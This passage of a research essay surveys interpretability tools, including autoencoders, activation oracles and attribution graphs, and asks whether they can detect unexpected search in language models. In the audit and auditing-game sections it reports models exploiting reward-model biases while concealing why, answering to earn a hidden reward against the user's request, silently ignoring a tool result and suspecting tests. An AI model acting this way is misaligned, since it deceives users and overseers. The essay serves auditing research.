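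This is a big improvement, but it depended on interventions, because the training labels came from altering transistors one at a time. Observation became more useful once the researchers had many examples of cause and effect in this chip. The links also changed over time. Altering one transistor affected many others at one moment and hardly any at another. Even with a perfect list of links for every moment, somebody would still have to work out that a certain group of transistors performs addition.

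### How many bits are useful?

The firehose proposal asks for observations that carry many bits, and activations certainly take up many bits. One vector of 7,168 numbers, at 16 bits each, occupies 114,688 bits. But the amount of storage says little about how much anyone can learn from the vector. If $Q$ is a yes-or-no question and $R$ is a recording, the information that $R$ gives about $Q$ is

$$I(Q;R) = H(Q) - H(Q \mid R) \le H(Q) \le 1 \text{ bit},$$

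where $H(Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer beforehand and $H(Q \mid R)$ is the uncertainty left after studying the recording. An exabyte of activations can't give more than one bit about whether a network searches.

In one sense, a recording adds almost no information, since anyone with the weights and the text could recompute it. It is useful because the computer has already calculated the intermediate results and set them out where people can examine them.

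A recording can still help despite the one-bit limit. It can answer many questions, including ones nobody had thought of when it was made. It can also suggest which questions to ask, which matters more for unanticipated search. Suppose researchers have 1,024 equally plausible explanations for a network's behaviour. Ten yes-or-no experiments, each ruling out half of the remaining explanations, would identify the right one. If the right explanation isn't among the 1,024, the experiments will eliminate all of them or leave a wrong one, and somebody will have to think of a new explanation.

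Looking at data can prompt a new explanation, as it did for the AlphaZero researchers, but it helps to know the subject already. Jonas and Kording could label the six components from the microprocessor only because they had the 25 known signals to compare them with. It is therefore better to judge a recording by how many good questions it leads to per hour of study than by its size.

### Reading a million features

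People have limited time to study a recording. If an SAE finds a million features and a person spends one minute on each, reading them all takes about 16,700 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. Twenty people could finish in about six months, so a large laboratory could do it once, but it might have to start again after retraining the model or the SAE.

Relationships between features are a much bigger problem. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and reading them at a minute each would take roughly 4.6 million years of full-time work. Nearly all the pairs are unimportant, but somebody has to find the ones that matter.

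A person also has to hold the explanation in mind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate a model only if it has a handful of interacting parts, and warns that a larger explanation may be correct without giving any insight. Engineers can understand a chip with thousands of transistors because they can think about an adder while ignoring the transistors inside it. A list of a million features has no larger units like the adder, so a person can't ignore the details in the same way.

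Researchers working on feature dictionaries have recognised that finding the features would not be enough to understand a network. A 2024 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work, describes very significant progress on superposition, the packing of more features into a vector than it has dimensions. It also describes five more hurdles expected before the final challenge of understanding the network.

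### Automated labels have to be checked

A language model can examine the features first and label each one. Besides the test with marked tokens, Heap and colleagues describe two other ways to score the labels. In simulation scoring, a model predicts the feature's activity at each token from the label alone, and the researchers compare the predictions with the real activity. This takes a lot of computation. Another test, called detection, takes less. In it, a model picks out, from several passages, those that should activate the feature.

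Labelling a million features mostly takes computing power, but people still have to decide whether to believe the labels. If 90 per cent are right, 100,000 are wrong. Checking a random sample of 100 and finding 90 correct would suggest that the true share is between about 83 and 94 per cent, but not which of the unchecked labels are wrong. An explanation of one response might involve ten features. If each label has an independent 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 35 per cent.

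Scores can also make a label look more precise than it is. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 10,000, and its label fits all of those passages but also 1 per cent of the others. In a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the label is right 99.5 per cent of the time. But in ordinary text, for every passage that activates the feature, about 100 others would fit the label without activating it, so an investigator who took the label literally would badly misjudge when the feature is active.

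Even an accurate label describes only when a feature is active, not whether the network uses the feature or learned it in training. To establish either, a checker needs the passages, a comparison with a random network like those of Heap and colleagues, and preferably an intervention. That takes far longer than the minute per feature assumed above.

Labels can also omit whatever the labeller has no words for. In *Neurons to Words*, Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger (2025) trained language models to translate activations directly into English. The activations came from the first layer of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. That layer produces 1,568 numbers for each image, and the researchers replaced each number with a letter representing one of five levels, from zero to very high. The training descriptions counted shapes from a fixed list of seven, such as corners and ellipses.

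Each artificial training image had one to four shapes, which allows 329 different descriptions, so a description can convey at most 8.4 bits about the 1,568 numbers. If the layer also detected something these descriptions don't cover, the translator would never have learned to mention it. Puglisi and colleagues chose familiar shapes to make the results easy to evaluate. A general-purpose labeller has a much larger vocabulary, but it may still describe a strange computation using the nearest familiar concept.

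### Patterns that appear by chance

Anyone exploring a large recording makes many choices, and some of them will favour results that look meaningful. Jonas and Kording say that they chose six components by hand because six gave the most interpretable result, and that they present particularly interpretable matches with the known signals. The match with the clock is probably genuine, since the correlation was strong and the chip does have a two-phase clock. With less prior knowledge, it would be hard to tell a genuine match from a coincidence.

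An analyst who tries every combination of ten layers, five numbers of clusters and four ways of preparing the data runs 200 analyses. If each has a 1 per cent chance of producing a striking pattern from noise, and the analyses are independent, the chance of at least one such pattern is 87 per cent. The usual corrections for multiple testing require the number of tests, which an analyst may not know after a week of exploring the data.

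The simplest safeguard is to set aside part of the recording before anyone looks at it. The analyst explores the rest, writes down exactly what pattern they found and what would count as finding it again, and then tests for it once on the part set aside. A pattern that had a 1 per cent chance of appearing by luck has only a 1 per cent chance of passing this test. Each conversation should be kept whole on one side of the split. Otherwise, neighbouring tokens could end up on both sides, and the test would partly repeat the original data.

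Held-out data protects against flukes, but not against misinterpreting a real pattern. The tuned transistors would probably show the same preferences in another recording of the same game. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example using an untrained version of the language model BERT, with random weights. The paper reports running 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and training a probe to predict whether each was positive or negative. The probe did better than chance on sentences it had not seen, although the network had learned nothing about sentiment. Random layers can preserve differences between words, which may be all the probe needs.

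A comparison with random networks would reveal this mistake, and as few as 20 can be enough for a p-value below 0.05. Another easy check is to rotate the activation vectors randomly. This keeps the distances between vectors the same but mixes up their individual numbers, so a claim about one number should no longer hold.

Analysts can test the interpretation more strictly by changing the conditions. If a transistor controls brightness, it should do so in other games, and altering it should change the picture. Analysts can also test their whole method on a system whose workings are known, as Jonas and Kording recommend. If the method can't find the adder in a microprocessor, its failure to find search in a language model is very weak evidence that the model does no search.

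These checks don't have to restrict the first look at a recording. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements because exploration is meant to produce hypotheses. An analyst can follow any pattern that looks interesting, as long as the evidence for it comes from data or experiments not used to find it.

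## Have open-ended methods found computations that nobody was looking for?

Open-ended methods have found at least one computation that researchers didn't expect. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that researchers set out to show that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't plan ahead when it writes rhyming verse, and found that it does.

### Planning a rhyme

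The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted features that usually precede a comparison, such as "like a", which helped set up the last word. The researchers had guessed that the model would write the second line word by word and deal with the rhyme only at the end. In that case, an attribution graph would have shown two parallel paths to the last word, one ensuring that it made sense and the other that it rhymed.

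Interventions confirmed that these features influenced how the line ended. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They also added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases.

Whether this was search depends on how much evaluation the definition requires. The model had at least two candidates, used one, and used the other when the first was suppressed, but the researchers didn't identify a separate step that compared them. "Carrot" and "grab it" might together activate "rabbit" more strongly than "habit", in which case the model would use the stronger candidate without further assessment. Adding up activations like this counts as evaluation only under a very loose definition.

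The planning was also only partly unanticipated. The researchers wanted to know whether the model plans, and picked a task where planning would be useful. The open-ended part was the graph, which showed the candidate words even though nobody had trained a probe for them. A test for only the two parallel paths would have come back negative and would not have shown what the model did instead. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the computation and that each graph takes a few hours to understand, even for prompts of a few dozen words.

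Later studies have split the claim into parts. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which the model represents the target rhyme at the end of the first line, from backward planning, in which that target shapes the words leading up to it. It requires both to count as planning, and reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reaches a narrower conclusion about the Qwen-3 models. Steering the rhyme features changed the rhyme in the larger models (8 to 14 billion parameters), which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers steered a model towards a new rhyme, kept the middle of the line it wrote, and let it finish the line without steering. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time, so the middle of the line apparently did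 little to set up the new one. This figure is somewhat inflated because the test included only poems that the models had originally rhymed successfully.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information that researchers can decode from information that the model uses. If a probe can predict the final word much better from one position than from others, that position holds a "planning-compatible" representation. The position is "causally active" only if replacing its activation with one from a run with a different target rhyme redirects the output. Recordings alone could identify planning-compatible representations but not causally active sites.

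### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method whose output people can simply read, whereas an attribution graph still has to be interpreted. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two modules, which both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser receives a single activation vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor estimates the vector from the description alone.

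Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the original vector $\mathbf{h}$ as the correct answer. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ close to the original. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2},$$

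where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Nobody has to label the activations, but human expectations still enter the training. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. They therefore first trained both modules on summaries of passages written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. They suggested features to consider, such as grammar, style and the direction of an argument, but did not include competing plans among them. They acknowledge that this stage introduces unknown biases.

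Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text rather than in a private code developed by the two modules.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The investigators already knew that early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, but they did not know why. In one case where the model answered in Russian, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

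They examined five such conversations, each with a different language. In all of them, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the answer began and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. This suggested that the model had wrongly inferred the user's native language, perhaps because of faulty training data. The researchers then found training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses were still in the original language. This is good confirmation because it came from outside the activations. However, the NLA had revealed an assumption about the user rather than a search.

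In another test, a user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491, and the researchers rigged the model's code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on that answer afterwards. An attribution graph supported this, with features for "ends in 91" having more influence than features for "ends in 92". There were two competing candidates, but one came from the tool, and the graph doesn't show the model assessing which was correct.

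The finding that sounds most like search comes from a toy experiment. The system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's output described the model as knowing that even numbers were rewarded, suspecting a test, and still weighing an even answer against an odd one.

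Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description. They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. The model then gave odd answers more often than it did with a random change. This confirms that the representation of the reward influenced the choice, but it doesn't show that the model weighed one option against the other. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface.

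Applying the same editing method to the carrot couplet, by replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and making related changes, altered Opus 4.6's rhyme about half the time. Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The audit also looked for signs that the model suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the 50 descriptions indicated such a suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 16 per cent of responses met this criterion in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, 26 per cent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1 per cent in ordinary conversations.

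A response counts if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so rare errors can inflate the rate. If each description had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly mentioning a test, about 5 per cent of responses would count by mistake. The low rate in ordinary conversations suggests that errors are rarer than this, although they could be more common in text that resembles a test. The rate generally fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic, which supports their interpretation. But they had decided in advance to measure the model's suspicion that it was being tested, so they didn't discover it through open-ended search.

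### What the descriptions leave out

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They could establish this only for claims about the text, which are much easier to check than claims about the model's reasoning.

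The method also takes a lot of compute. Describing one layer's activations for every token of a 1,500-token conversation would require about 750,000 tokens of output. The researchers consider it impractical to describe every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An investigator could use an NLA to read selected parts of a firehose recording, but would need a method that takes less compute to select them.

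The verbaliser reads only one vector at a time, which is its most serious limitation for studying search. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs currently give no insight into how representations combine across layers or which algorithms a model runs. A description might mention two candidate rhymes without showing how the model chose between them. Because the verbaliser is itself a language model, it could also add a plausible account of the original model comparing options when no such comparison took place.

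### A planted objective

An auditing game lets investigators check their conclusions against a known answer. For a game first played in 2025, Anthropic trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Some of its training documents described a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases while concealing the reason. An auditor wins by discovering that the model uses what it learned about reward-model biases to exploit them.

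According to Anthropic, some interpretability tools let auditors win earlier rounds, but did so by helping them trace the odd behaviour to the training data. AI auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the fictional documents and failed with one trained without them. The successful SAE may therefore have served mainly as a way to search for incriminating data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 play the game, and trained the NLA only on generic text. Without access to the target model's training data, the auditor won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the NLA and less than 3 per cent without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. The SAE showed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what connected them. The NLA mainly helped the auditor connect the habits and didn't significantly increase the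 number it found.

Access to internals through the NLA gave no benefit to auditors who could search only the data from the first stage of training, where the answer was easy to find. They often typed in "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately.

The advantage without training data is real, but the auditor still failed in about seven of eight games, even though it had been told that the model was misaligned and that there was a root cause to find. The researchers also had earlier evidence about which layer to use. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where previous work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model often produced text about particular biases but not about reward models. Winning required identifying information the model had learned, not how it selected its actions, so the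 game doesn't test whether these tools can detect search.

### Asking questions of activations

Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic describes training them to answer questions about hidden instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about texts, and predict the text before or after a given activation. In one test, the target model gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to say it. The researchers gave its activations to the oracle and asked, "What is the secret word?" On three of four auditing tasks like this, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method.

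Anthropic acknowledges that oracles only answer the questions investigators think to ask, and says that SAEs could in principle reveal meaning that nobody was looking for. NLAs share this advantage because they generate descriptions without needing a specific question.

Oracles have also done badly on more realistic tasks. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, researchers tested oracles mainly on the reasoning model Qwen 3 32B. When they asked an oracle to predict the model's answer to an arithmetic problem, it kept naming the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whatever the problem. When they asked whether a user's stated preference had influenced the model's answer, the AUROC was about 0.55 to 0.60 (guessing gives 0.5). A probe reached 0.77 on the same activations, but the researchers scored it on its training data, so this figure is probably too high.

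Another test kept the words constant while changing the information available to the model. The model solved some problems with complete information and others with a crucial fact missing. The researchers then inserted identical neutral phrases into both kinds of solution and gave the oracle the activations for those phrases. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing, which suggests that it relied mostly on the words.

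The test most relevant to search was about backtracking, where a reasoning model writes something like "Wait" and changes its approach. The researchers selected 2,300 such moments where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious, and asked the oracle what the model was uncertain about or which alternatives it was considering. In about 5 per cent of cases, the oracle gave a correct, specific answer that another language model couldn't infer from the preceding text.

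In 15 cases, they edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, but didn't change the tokens being examined. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight of these, each time by repeating a keyword from just before the examined tokens. It may have been reconstructing nearby text, which was a large part of its training. It did better when given a list of four possible reasons, choosing correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a language model that saw only the words, though with 15 questions that is a difference of about three answers.

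The oracle was much better at detecting a small vector that the researchers had added to make the model talk like a pirate. It did so before any sign of the change appeared in the text. This may help explain why oracles do well on models with planted behaviours.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Researchers often plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that this can leave a constant mark on the activations, even when the model reads unrelated text. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens:

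$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{n,j} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{original}}_{n,j}\right).$$

Here $j$ is the token's position and $N$ is the number of texts. Averaging makes a constant difference easier to detect. Suppose fine-tuning shifts every activation by 1 in some direction, while other differences between the two models vary randomly from text to text with a standard deviation of 10. The shift would be hard to see in one text. Over 10,000 texts, the random part of the average shrinks to about 0.1, but the shift remains 1. A search that moved activations by 1 on only one text in 10,000 would add 0.0001 to the average, which is too small to detect against random variation of about 0.1.

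The researchers converted these average differences into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary" and "masterful", although the texts were unrelated to baking. Adding the differences to the models' activations made the models produce text resembling their fine-tuning data. Compared with investigators that could only question the models, an AI investigator with these results did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The study covered 33 fine-tuned models, including some that hid a secret word, like the model in Anthropic's oracle test.

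The researchers suspect that the mark is a form of overfitting, caused by fine-tuning examples that all share a theme. Mixing in ordinary training text mostly removed the mark, although in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may not be realistic stand-ins for models with broader training.

Good results on planted behaviours may therefore be weak evidence that a method would find natural ones. A search routine that emerged during ordinary training would probably not have a single theme, and investigators would have no nearly identical model without the routine to compare against. The same caution applies to the backdoored models that Haselhorst and colleagues and Zhong and Raghunathan used to test their detectors. It applies less clearly to the auditing game, because the model in that game learned 47 varied behaviours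 in several stages of training and the low win rate suggests that its objective was not easy to detect.

### Rediscovering the Sokoban agent's plans

The Sokoban agent developed planning without anyone deliberately building it in. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) used this agent to test Station, an environment in which several AI agents do research, publish papers for one another and choose their own directions. Chung also co-wrote the original Sokoban study.

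Each run began with six agents, based on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They received the trained Sokoban agent and the game, but not the original paper or internet access. They could run any experiments, and each of the three runs used between 34 and 57 hours of experiment time. Their main research question was whether a Sokoban agent of this kind forms internal plans and how the plans guide its behaviour, so they did not have to discover for themselves that planning was worth investigating.

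Before the runs, Du and Chung divided the original findings into a list of 11: four about probing for future moves or states, four about how plans develop, and three about interventions. An automated grader credited a finding only if the final report stated it and gave evidence for it. One of the original authors independently assessed six reports without knowing which system produced them, and agreed with the grader on 64 of 66 judgments. The table compares Station with two other automated research systems.

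| System tested by Du and Chung | Probing | How plans develop | Interventions | All 11 findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 99.1% | 63.9% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| AI Scientist-v2, using Claude | 52.8% | 0% | 0% | 19.2% |
| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 6.1% |

Station recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings. Early on, the other systems often chose unsuitable things to probe for, which held back their later work on plans and interventions. NicholasKees and janus saw the same weakness in narrow tests.

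Station's agents didn't discover that the Sokoban agent plans both forward from boxes and backward from targets, which Bush and colleagues had seen by drawing the probes' outputs on the board. Station's agents had the data and probes they needed to find this pattern, since they could inspect everything in the network's memory and had found similar concepts to probe for. A person looking at the drawings might have noticed it.

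The agents may also have known some of the answers already. The original paper came out in April 2025, and the models' training cutoffs range from January 2025 to January 2026. Du and Chung can't rule out that the models had seen the paper, but they point out that the other systems and direct questioning failed to recover most of the findings, and that a report had to include experimental evidence to receive credit.

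Du and Chung also set two tasks with no known answer. One concerned subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait, such as a preference for cats, by training on another model's apparently unrelated output, such as lists of numbers. The agents varied the rank of the fine-tuning, which limits how complex a change it can make to the weights. They found that the trait transferred best at intermediate ranks, which was surprising because a higher rank gives the model more room to learn. Human researchers independently reported the same pattern after the agents' training cutoff. Later work found that the pattern both groups reported disappears when researchers tune the learning rate separately for each rank and use enough data.
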